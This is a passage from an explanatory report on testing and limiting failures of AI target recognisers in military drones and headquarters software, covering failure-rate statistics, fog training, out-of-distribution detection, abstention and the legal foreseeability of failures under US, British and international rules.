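
If 80 percent is at 60 degrees, it is

0.1 × 58.1 + 0.1 × 41.2 + 0.8 × 20.5 = 26.3 percent.

The model and the test results are the same in both cases. An air force that doesn't know its future profile can instead calculate the profile it would need for the recogniser to be right at least half the time. It would have to use the recogniser at 30 degrees about 70 percent of the time, assuming the remaining use was split evenly between the other two angles. Enemy air defences might make that impossible by forcing the air force's aircraft to fly closer or higher.

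For rare failures, the profile can matter much more. In the junction simulations, the car crashed about 1.5 times per million runs when the other vehicle came from one direction, but 757 times per million when it came from another. If all four directions were equally common, the overall rate would be about 218 per million. A tester who simulated only the safest direction would have underestimated that rate by a factor of about 150.

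Reweighting old results in this way works only if the system behaves the same in each condition as it did in the test. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested this with a program that predicts which customers will leave a music service. They estimated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the mix of customers changed, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When a simulated database fault replaced many customers' activity figures with zeros, it was off by 0.16, while assuming nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

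The method failed because it treated customers with missing records as customers who had stopped listening. Headquarters software that counts missing ammunition reports as zeros would fail in the same way. Testers should therefore find out whether the battlefield or the data pipeline has changed before they recalculate a score.

### Very low failure rates and prior evidence

In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued that nobody can establish very low software failure rates by testing alone. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is no more than one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to show that a system meets that target. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 342 years.

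They also rejected two apparent ways around this. One is to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as engineers fix faults, but nobody can check that the trend continues into a range too low to measure. The other is to run several independently written programs and assume that they will rarely fail together. If two recognisers each fail independently once in 10,000 cases, both will fail on the same case once in 100 million. If a tenth of their failures coincide, both will fail on the same case once in 100,000, and showing that the overlap is smaller would take the same impractical amount of testing.

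This argument matters mainly for rare but grave errors, such as mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher. A few hundred realistic trials can measure the error rate of a recogniser that misses one tank in five, but ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 for the ambulance error would take 300,000 error-free encounters with ambulances. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise notes that reliable components need large amounts of data, and concludes that engineers should state how uncertain their estimates are.

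Supporters of Bayesian methods reply that testers usually have some evidence before the first trial, such as results from an earlier version, an analysis of the design, or experience with similar systems. With Bayesian methods, testers express this evidence as a starting probability and update it with each trial.

Suppose such evidence makes an army 90 percent confident that its drone makes a certain grave error only once in 100,000 flights. The other 10 percent is the chance that the rate is really one in 1,000. The drone then makes 3,000 flights without the error. This had a 97 percent chance of happening if the drone is good and a 5 percent chance if it is bad, so the army's confidence rises to

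(0.9 × 0.97) / (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 99.4 percent.

By the 3/n rule, even 95 percent confidence would have taken 300,000 clean flights.

The saving comes from the starting assumptions, however. If the worse possibility is a rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, a bad drone would get through 3,000 clean flights 74 percent of the time, so the flights do little to expose it. The table shows the army's confidence after those flights, in percent:

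| Confidence before the flights | If the worse rate is 1 in 1,000 | If the worse rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99.4 | 92 |
| 50 | 95 | 57 |

Some Bayesian statisticians deal with this by choosing the least favourable starting assumptions consistent with what the experts are willing to assert. This protects against wishful thinking but gives up part of the saving.

Without strong prior evidence, Bayesian methods give much the same answer as Butler and Finelli. The software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in the 1990s that if testers begin with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing would therefore have an even chance of lasting another thousand, and a much lower chance of getting through a whole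 campaign.

War tends to weaken prior evidence when an army most needs it. A model's record on one front may not apply on another, or after the model is retrained. An army that was 90 percent confident last year might reasonably be only 50 percent confident after the enemy changes its camouflage. In the less favourable column of the table, 3,000 clean flights would then raise its confidence only to 57 percent, and only if those flights included the new camouflage.

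## Reducing and containing failures before a system is fielded

If tests show that the tank-finding drone misses most tanks in fog, its developers can try to remove the weakness by training the model on foggy images. If the drone is still unreliable, its software can detect fog and pass doubtful frames to a person. The army can also limit the harm, for instance by grounding the drone on foggy days. Removing the weakness is better where it works, because the other two measures make the drone less useful.

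### Filling gaps in the training data

The obvious way to fill a gap is to photograph the missing condition, and even a few photographs can help a lot. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle, from the Leopard tank to the BTR-80 troop carrier, and tested it on 449 real photographs. They measured mean average precision, a score of up to 100 that combines recall and precision. With simulated images alone, the detector scored 26.6. Adding real photographs gave these scores:

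| Training images of each type | With 8 real photographs | With 24 real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Plus 150 images simulated from 3D models | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Plus another 150 from an AI image generator | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Sixteen extra photographs of each vehicle type raised the score about as much as 300 synthetic images did. The table slightly understates how much real data the detector needed, because the researchers used ten more photographs of each type to pick the best version of every model. The photographs came from the web and mostly show vehicles close up, whereas a drone's targets are often small and distant.

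Generated images may not show the condition developers ask for. When the researchers described a vehicle partly hidden behind boulders and seen at an angle, the generator tended to produce one in plain view from the front. They got the right viewpoints by supplying outlines taken from 3D models, which raised scores by about four points with eight photographs but made little difference with 24. A team that generated a thousand images of "tanks behind nets" without checking them might get mostly tanks in the open and wrongly record the gap as closed.

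A detector trained on synthetic images of the place where it will be used can outperform one trained on real images from somewhere else. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026) compared a landmine detector trained on 22,756 real frames from Italy with one trained on 1,000 synthetic scenes, testing both in the United States. The detector trained on synthetic scenes had an F1 score of 0.58, and the one trained on real frames had 0.39. The comparison slightly favours the synthetic scenes, because the researchers built them from a handful of unlabelled photographs of the American site. But an army can often get a few photographs of a place where it can't lay and label mines.

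Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) report in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from Dutch and Swedish defence laboratories, that adding variety to synthetic images often helps more than making them look realistic. Radar simulators involve a trade-off between variety and realism. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, a faithful but slow simulator produces too narrow a range of images, while a fast, crude one may produce images that don't overlap with real ones at all. Hofmeijer and colleagues also warn that more varied training images may still not include what the system meets in use, because nobody can anticipate every variation.

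Before generating synthetic training data, an army should search its own archives for real data. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites an experiment in which models trained on an image generator's output did consistently worse than models trained on real pictures from the generator's training data. The real pictures may be hard to find, however. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) cites a survey in which only 13 percent of active-duty American personnel said their agency had the systems to label data effectively, and 65 percent said that troops spend more time looking for the right data than using it.

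### Training on degraded images

Developers can also degrade clear images that they already have. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, did this with a detector that looks for drones in the sky. They trained one version on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and artificially foggy ones. The scores are a stricter form of mean average precision, which also requires the box around each drone to fit closely:

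| Artificial fog in the test | Trained on clear images | Trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Lightest | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| Moderate | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| Thickest | 2.2 | 9.3 |

Fog training made the detector usable in moderate fog, but it still failed in the thickest fog and lost about five points in clear air. If it met only clear air and moderate fog, the fog-trained detector would do better than the version trained without fog only when more than roughly 14 percent of the frames were foggy.

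The gain in real fog is unknown because the researchers used the same formula to add fog to the training and test images. The formula makes fog thickest at the centre of the image, whereas real fog hides distant objects most.

Some tests on real weather are less encouraging. *FlyAwareV2* (2025) reports tests of models that label the parts of a town in drone images. A model trained on synthetic images of clear weather scored 48.7 percent on real daytime images and 12.9 percent in real fog. Training on synthetic rain instead raised the score in real rain from 37.4 to 45.0 percent but lowered it in clear daylight to 38.5 percent. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tests standard recipes for distorting training images on a different task, finding matching points in two photographs. On photographs with natural defects, three common recipes lowered the model's score from 62.8 to between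 57.5 and 62.0, and the best combination raised it to only 64.5.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), by contrast, finds that models' average scores on artificially degraded images correlate strongly with their average scores on images degraded in the real world. These results are compatible because artificial fog and rain can show which of several models is generally sturdier, even though training on them may not help in one particular kind of real weather. A team that retrains for fog therefore needs a few hundred real foggy images for the final test, even if it has none to spare for training.

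Another approach is to clean the image before it reaches the detector. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on foggy images and found that the training helped more consistently. Cleaning helped most when the detector had been trained only on clear images, which makes it a reasonable stopgap for a model that an army can't retrain. Detection didn't improve in proportion to how clear the images looked, so testers should judge cleaning software only by how many tanks the detector finds.

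### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. They would have missed the combine harvester that a model called a truck with 92.6 percent confidence. Others use the model's internal summary of an image, a list of numbers that it computes just before choosing a label. One common detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance,

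distance = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where z is the summary of the new image, μ_c is the average summary of the training images in class c, and Σ describes how much summaries normally vary around these averages. An image scores high if its summary differs from every class in ways that training images rarely did.

Researchers usually report two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. FPR95 has two definitions, which buyers can easily confuse. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 95 percent of abnormal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that set off a false alarm. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) sets the threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs, and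 FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are also accepted. A lower FPR95 is better under both definitions.

Detectors do well when new images look very different from the training images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that one popular detector, ReAct, had an AUROC of 0.96 and an FPR95 of 17 percent on nature photographs, but 0.73 and 78 percent on images that closely resembled the training classes.

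Aerial images seem to be among the harder cases for detecting distribution shift. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a model on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another that showed the same kinds of scene. Accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent. Six detectors performed poorly, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 and FPR95s between 83 and 88 percent. Depending on whether FPR95 counts unfamiliar or ordinary images as positives, a drone with such a detector would either raise false alarms on more than four fifths of ordinary images or miss more than four fifths of unfamiliar ones.

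Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better detection formulas won't solve this problem. A model learns only the features that separate its training classes, so its summary of an image may omit the features that distinguish a new object from those classes. They trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Training had not required the features that tell a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Larger models, more data and training on examples of strange inputs didn't remove the problem either.

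Their argument applies most clearly to new kinds of object. For familiar objects in new conditions, an alarm often doesn't mean the model is wrong, as Rainey and colleagues found with radar images. Almansour and Tonguz's model still got 84 percent of the new photographs right, so even a perfect detector of new conditions would have raised most of its alarms over correct answers.

Designers should also decide what an alarm means. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside the approved conditions from inputs within them that the model never learned properly. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the approved conditions, while a rare European sign is within them but may be missing from the training data. If a drone flies into a snowstorm, and its manual rules out flying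 in one, the crew should bring it home. If it meets an unusual but permitted type of truck, the crew can carry on and the developers should collect more pictures of that type.

### False alarms and late alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a drone records 10,000 frames, and 100 of them are unlike anything in its training data. A detector that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar frames will flag 95 of them. If it also raises false alarms on 5 percent of familiar frames, it will flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16 percent, will be correct.

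If 20 percent of the frames are unfamiliar, as might happen when the army moves to a new region, 83 percent of the same detector's alarms will be correct. If only 1 percent are unfamiliar, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below 1 percent for half of its alarms to be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 83 percent, about 1.1 percent of its alarms would be correct, hardly better than picking frames at random.

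Comparing a batch of images with the training data works better than judging each image alone, because small differences add up. Almansour and Tonguz tried batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with batch size, though one method did well even with 16. But the drone has to collect the batch first, and their timings exclude this delay because it depends on the mission. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and takes one picture a second covers 320 metres while it collects 16 pictures, and nearly 1.3 kilometres while it collects 64. Video fills a batch much faster, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical and add little information. A batch alarm also can't identify which labels are wrong. It can help operators decide whether to keep using the drone in a particular valley, but it comes too late for a decision about a truck already in view.

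### Abstaining from an answer

A system that abstains withholds its answer in doubtful cases. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the usual formal version, in which a function g(x) equals 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it abstains. Designers then trade the share of inputs answered against

error rate = P(wrong answer | g(x) = 1),

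the chance of a mistake among the answers given.

Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, measured this trade for models that map disasters in satellite images. They trained several copies of each model and combined three signs of trouble: unusual terrain, an unfamiliar internal summary, and disagreement among the copies. The table gives the percentage of answered images on which the map was too poor to use:

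| Task | All answered | Three quarters answered | Half answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 33 | 22 | 9 |
| Floods | 21 | 15 | 11 |
| Landslides | 53 | 47 | 43 |

For burn scars, abstention removed most of the failures, but analysts also had to check some good maps. Of 100 images, the system passed 50 to analysts, and about 28 of those maps were bad and 22 were good. For landslides, where the system had only 225 training images, abstaining on half the images hardly helped. Disagreement among the copies of the model was the most reliable sign of failure across all three tasks. To combine the signs, the system needed labelled examples of the model's failures, which an army may not have for conditions it has never encountered.

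Designers can choose the threshold so that the error rate among answered cases provably stays below a limit. But *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that such guarantees hold only on average over the data used to set the threshold. A system could meet a 5 percent limit with error rates of 2 percent in clear air and 32 percent in fog, if a tenth of the answered frames were foggy. Designers can set a separate threshold for fog, but only if they have enough labelled foggy images to calculate it.

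Abstention also can't help with an object the model never detected. In Levy Birkental and colleagues' tests, fog mostly made detections disappear, so there was no doubtful label to withhold. To cover such misses, the software has to assess the whole frame, for example by measuring its contrast, and report that visibility is too poor, rather than that there is no tank.

### Restricting use and adding sensors

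Restricting the conditions in which a system is used is the surest way to avoid a failure that retraining hasn't fixed. Suppose an army requires a score of at least 40 from Levy Birkental and colleagues' drone detector. The version trained on clear images could then be used only in clear air, while the other version could also be used in light and moderate fog. Crews would need a limit they can judge by eye, such as "don't rely on the detector if you can't see the tree line at 800 metres". If fog thicker than that is common, the enemy will notice when the detector is out of use and fly drones then.

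A second sensor can allow a system to be used in a wider range of conditions. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each detect 80 percent of tanks and each raise a false alarm on 5 percent of empty frames. If the software reports a tank only when both agree, and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to 0.25 percent of empty frames. But the software then finds only 64 percent of tanks, and an enemy can hide a tank by defeating either sensor.

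The errors are often not independent. If heated decoys stand in 2 percent of the empty frames and always fool both sensors, the pair will raise false alarms at least eight times as often as the calculation suggests. Fog can also impair both sensors. According to reports cited by Levy Birkental and colleagues, dense fog and light rain or drizzle made both visual and thermal cameras much less effective when drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours. Two sensors can also fail together because their models learned from the same wrong labels, or because both rely on the same satellite position.

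Sensors that work on different physical principles are a better choice. Pouladi and colleagues cite research in which combining complementary sensors improved detection in fog and other bad weather that the system had not seen in training. Testers can check a pair by recording how often both sensors are wrong on the same frame in each condition, instead of multiplying their individual error rates.

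### Expiry dates for database entries

Headquarters software needs a different kind of limit, because an old target entry looks the same as a new one. An army can give each entry an expiry date, after which the software won't offer it as a target until someone has checked it against recent evidence. Officials reportedly ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the Minab strike, which is an argument for blocking expired entries rather than just flagging them.

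The right interval between checks depends on how quickly entries go wrong. The recorded position of a tank might be out of date within minutes. For sites that change at the rate assumed earlier, one in 1,000 a year, checking each one annually keeps the share of wrong entries to about 0.1 percent or less. For a list of 10,000 sites, this means about 27 checks a day. Monthly checks would cut the maximum to less than 0.01 percent but require about 330 checks a day. A sensible army would check sites near homes and schools more often than isolated radar stations, and would shorten the intervals once fighting starts, when soldiers leave barracks and refugees may move in.

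The date should record when somebody last verified the fact, not when somebody last edited the entry. Otherwise a clerk who corrects the spelling of a town's name could make a ten-year-old fact look newly verified.

### Safe defaults and ignored warnings

Before fielding, designers should choose what the system will do by default on each mission when its software abstains or an entry expires. A reconnaissance drone can send the picture without a label, and headquarters software can show a missing ammunition report as a blank instead of a zero. An attack drone might break off and fly to an empty area that its crew chose before take-off. For a system that defends a ship against missiles, holding fire may be more dangerous than firing. An enemy may also learn to trigger the default. If a drone turns back whenever its picture is too smoky, an enemy can cheaply stop it by burning tyres, so red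 teams should attack the default as well as the recogniser.

Operators also need to know which failures occurred in testing, and under what conditions, so they know when to look for themselves. For example, "In smoke that hides half a tank, the system misses about four tanks in ten and still shows high confidence" is a more useful warning than "Performance may be degraded in adverse weather."

Warnings during a mission are less dependable, partly because most of the 590 alarms in the example above are false. If checking an alarm takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes nearly five hours. An operator with one hour can check 120 and will find about 19 of the 95 unfamiliar frames. After dozens of false alarms in a row, many people will start dismissing them unread. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies on monitoring machine learning, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025)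 find that practitioners in ordinary businesses already struggle with such alert fatigue, even without the dangers of combat.

The review recommends giving alarms more context. It describes a shop whose software detects a sudden drop in visits by younger customers. The cause might be an advertising campaign aimed at older people, a competitor's sale, or stale data, and each calls for a different response. Similarly, a sudden drop in reports from one district could mean that the fighting has stopped, that the unit is under attack, or that a link has failed. If the alarm also shows when the link last worked, the officer doesn't have to look it up. Even then, officers under pressure to approve targets quickly may click past the alarm, so the most serious warnings should stop the process until a second person allows it to continue.

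### From a test result to a recorded risk

Suppose testers find that in fog the drone often labels farm trucks as tanks. The developers and the army respond in stages:

| Measure | Result for farm trucks in fog |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 200 trucks labelled "tank" |
| Retrain with foggy images | 5 of 200 |
| Withhold the label when contrast is low | 1 of the 120 trucks that still get a label |
| Forbid attack flights when visibility is below 500 metres | 0 of 240 labelled trucks in a fresh test |

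The last row requires new trucks because the developers chose the contrast threshold using the old ones. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of trucks mislabeled as tanks could still be as high as 1.25 percent. If the army expects the drone to label 480 trucks in permitted fog during a season, it should plan for up to six of these errors. It can ask for more tests, and another 240 without an error would halve that figure. It can also forbid attacks in any fog, but it would lose those flying hours.

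If the army decides to go ahead, the six possible false tanks are its residual risk. The record should state the failure, the test results, the restrictions, and the assumptions behind the number: that the fog is natural, that the enemy isn't disguising tanks as farm trucks, and that an operator has time to look at each target before an attack. It should also name the person who accepts the risk, who must be chosen according to each country's rules. That person should sign the record, because someone who has to answer for six false tanks is more likely to ask whether the operator will really have time to look at each target.

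Engineers usually keep such records in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues stress that developers should respond to a failed test by collecting more data or changing the requirements, and that the system must keep checking during use whether the safety case still holds. Acceptance of this drone should lapse if developers retrain the model, crews report more fog than planned for, or the drone mistakes a truck carrying a family for a tank.

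## When a data failure counts as foreseeable in testing rules and law

A failure is legally foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same job, with the information they had or should have had, would have guarded against failures of that kind. Predicting a failure means saying what will happen or how likely it is, but foreseeability is a standard for judging people, who can fall short of it even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident. For example, an official who signs off on the risk that a system will mistake six farm trucks for tanks has foreseen those mistakes in the legal sense, even without knowing which trucks they will be.

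British judges worked out much of the law on foreseeable harm in ordinary accident cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords found the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid at a factory, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted over a worker. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable because it could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption.

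The decisions are hard to reconcile, and they differ because some courts described the category more broadly than others. A court could equally describe the same drone failure as "bad visibility", which everyone foresees, or as "low sun scattered by fog", which few people do. Civil courts rarely hear negligence claims about combat, so these cases illustrate the standard but don't bind armies.

The American judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

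B < P · L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose test flights in fog cost $200,000 and would let an army prevent a wrongful attack, which it values at a loss of $20 million. The chance of such an attack over a season might be anywhere from 2 to 50 percent. The expected loss is then between $400,000 and $10 million, so the army should fly the tests even though it hardly knows P. The law of war doesn't use this formula, but the example shows how a duty can be clear when the rate of failure is not.

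### What the American rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so headquarters software that only ranks targets probably falls outside it.

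The directive requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Testing must give the same confidence that the weapon will stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or break off or ask the operator if it cannot, and that it is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

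The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, so no American developer can call them unforeseeable as categories. The list ends with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which also covers unknown unknowns. But the duty to minimise failure only means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. The directive explicitly does not require the lowest possible risk.

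An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objthat commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This definition fits a drone that is sent to attack tanks and hits a farm truck, but it fits failures caused by stale data less well. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a building because an old entry lists it as a barracks, but it is now a school. The officer intended to hit that building but did not intend to hit a school.

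Two changes from the 2012 version weaken the duty somewhat. In 2012, the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training "will ensure" these results. Paul Scharre, in commentary published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the new wording, "sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, since no finite test can ensure results, but the directive attaches no number to it, so an official could call either 300 clean trials or 3,000 sufficient. The 2023 version also limits the adversaries to those taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures". This limit works as a loose threat model, under which testers must try nets and heated decoys but not every countermeasure a laboratory could devise.

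Before fielding an autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that tests covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. They also check that:

- someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way people use the weapon
- engineers have shown that they can reprogram it quickly
- lawyers have completed a review.

A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against missiles. The Deputy Secretary can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. However, the waiver clause covers only the review. A separate section requires testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

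The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing requires the independent test set to include out-of-distribution examples and to allow for wrong or spurious inputs. Test plans must identify conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, including poisoned data. To judge whether a test is adequate, the manual suggests, for example, measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and identifying which combinations of features occur in the field but not in the dataset. Testers must also document unexpected outcomes. This record also matters legally, because nobody who received it can later claim not to have known about them. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

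Guidebooks are only advisory, but they can raise the standard of care. The February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing recommends reporting worst-case results as well as averages, so a team that reported only an average would struggle to argue that a reasonable team would have done the same. That September, the Department of Defense (2025) issued a second guidebook, for autonomous systems, which lists Directive 3000.09 among the policies testers must take into account.

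### Revisions in progress, and the British rule

Pentagon officials said in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 needed updating. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The revision was still pending when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed it on 24 July. No revision appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

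The memorandum could widen the duty because it calls for robust AI and defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive adopts that definition, a developer could no longer excuse every failure in snow on the grounds that the manual excluded snow.

Congress may also write the directive's review process into law. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would do this and specify criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could change what counts as foreseeable, because every programme would be expected to know about the failures that others had reported. Senate Democrats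 blocked the bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, and War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported in the autumn that it had not advanced since.

Britain's counterpart is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It implements five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires those responsible for a system to act in advance against "unexpected or unintended" harms, and another requires systems to be demonstrably reliable. Because nobody can design a test for a specific harm they don't expect, the requirement to act against unexpected harms must in practice mean searching for unlisted failures and limiting the damage that any failure can do.

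### Weapons reviews and feasible precautions

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the Red Cross commentary on the treaty, reviewers consider the weapon's normal use as they anticipate it at the time and need not foresee every possible misuse, so the review itself applies a test of foreseeability. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, including of modified weapons.

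Article 57 of the same protocol requires the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Britain, like many other states, takes "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the duty to take feasible precautions already applies to autonomous weapons, without any new treaty.

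The two duties call for different evidence from testers:

| | Weapons review | Precautions in attack |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before a state adopts or modifies a weapon | Before and during each attack |
| Who decides | Government lawyers, with engineers' help | Commanders and planners |
| Question | Can this weapon be aimed at military targets in normal use? | What can we do here, today, to spare civilians? |
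| Useful test result | How often it takes civilian objects for targets, in each expected condition | Limits that a crew can recognise, and error rates near those limits |

Lawyers and commanders need more detail than an overall accuracy of 97 percent. A lawyer needs to know that the drone labelled 12 of 200 farm trucks in fog as tanks, and a commander needs to know that most of these errors disappear when visibility is above 500 metres. If jamming cuts the link after launch, nobody can cancel the attack, so the commander has to take precautions beforehand, such as limiting the drone's search time and area.

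A legal review depends on the test file that the lawyers receive. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone systems that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within 10 days of getting the required information. The memo also bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk. Much depends on whether officials count a move from desert to snow as a material change. Such a move often isn't material for hardware, but it can be the largest change a learned model faces.

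### Predictability in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. In 2019, their expert group agreed on guiding principles, one of which makes risk assessment and mitigation part of designing, developing, testing and deploying a weapon but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes the report as setting out "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiations.

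The review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

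The Red Cross wants the instrument to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its 2021 position would rule out those whose effects people cannot *sufficiently* understand, predict and explain. Without that qualifier, the ban would cover any weapon with a learned recogniser, since nobody can predict each of its errors. An army might meet the standard by showing that a drone mistakes fewer than one truck in 100 for a tank in clear air, and by using it only in those conditions. Without test results in fog, the army could not meet the standard for use in fog. A rule of this kind would therefore probably depend on test evidence, and states would still have to agree on what "sufficiently" means.

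### A failure found in tests and ignored

Suppose testers report the 12 trucks in 200, the army fields the drone without retraining or restricting it, and on a foggy morning it kills a farmer. The army knew about this category of failure and had measured its rate. If the commander had the report, flying the drone in that fog was a failure to take feasible precautions, unless there was no practicable alternative. If somebody kept the report from the commander, that person bears most of the blame. The Minab strike would resemble this case if officials ignored the warnings that CNN's sources described.

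Criminal guilt is harder to establish because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires that a person meant to cause a result or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The drone has a 6 percent chance of mislabeling any one truck in fog. If it meets 50 such trucks and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95 percent. The official who approved the drone for the whole season could therefore hardly say that a mistake was unlikely, though an officer who launches a single flight can truthfully say so.

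This suggests that responsibility for a known unknown belongs mainly with whoever decides to field the system. It isn't settled whether a court would add up the risks this way. Prosecutors might do better arguing recklessness, which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general.

### A listed condition that nobody tested

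Suppose the team listed snow but tested only in summer, and the drone hits a civilian vehicle in January. The list proves that the team foresaw the category, and without a test in snow, nobody can claim to have thought the risk was small. A programme manager who released the drone with no warning about snow would have a weak defence. If the manual stated plainly that the drone was untested in snow, a commander who used it there anyway would bear more responsibility.

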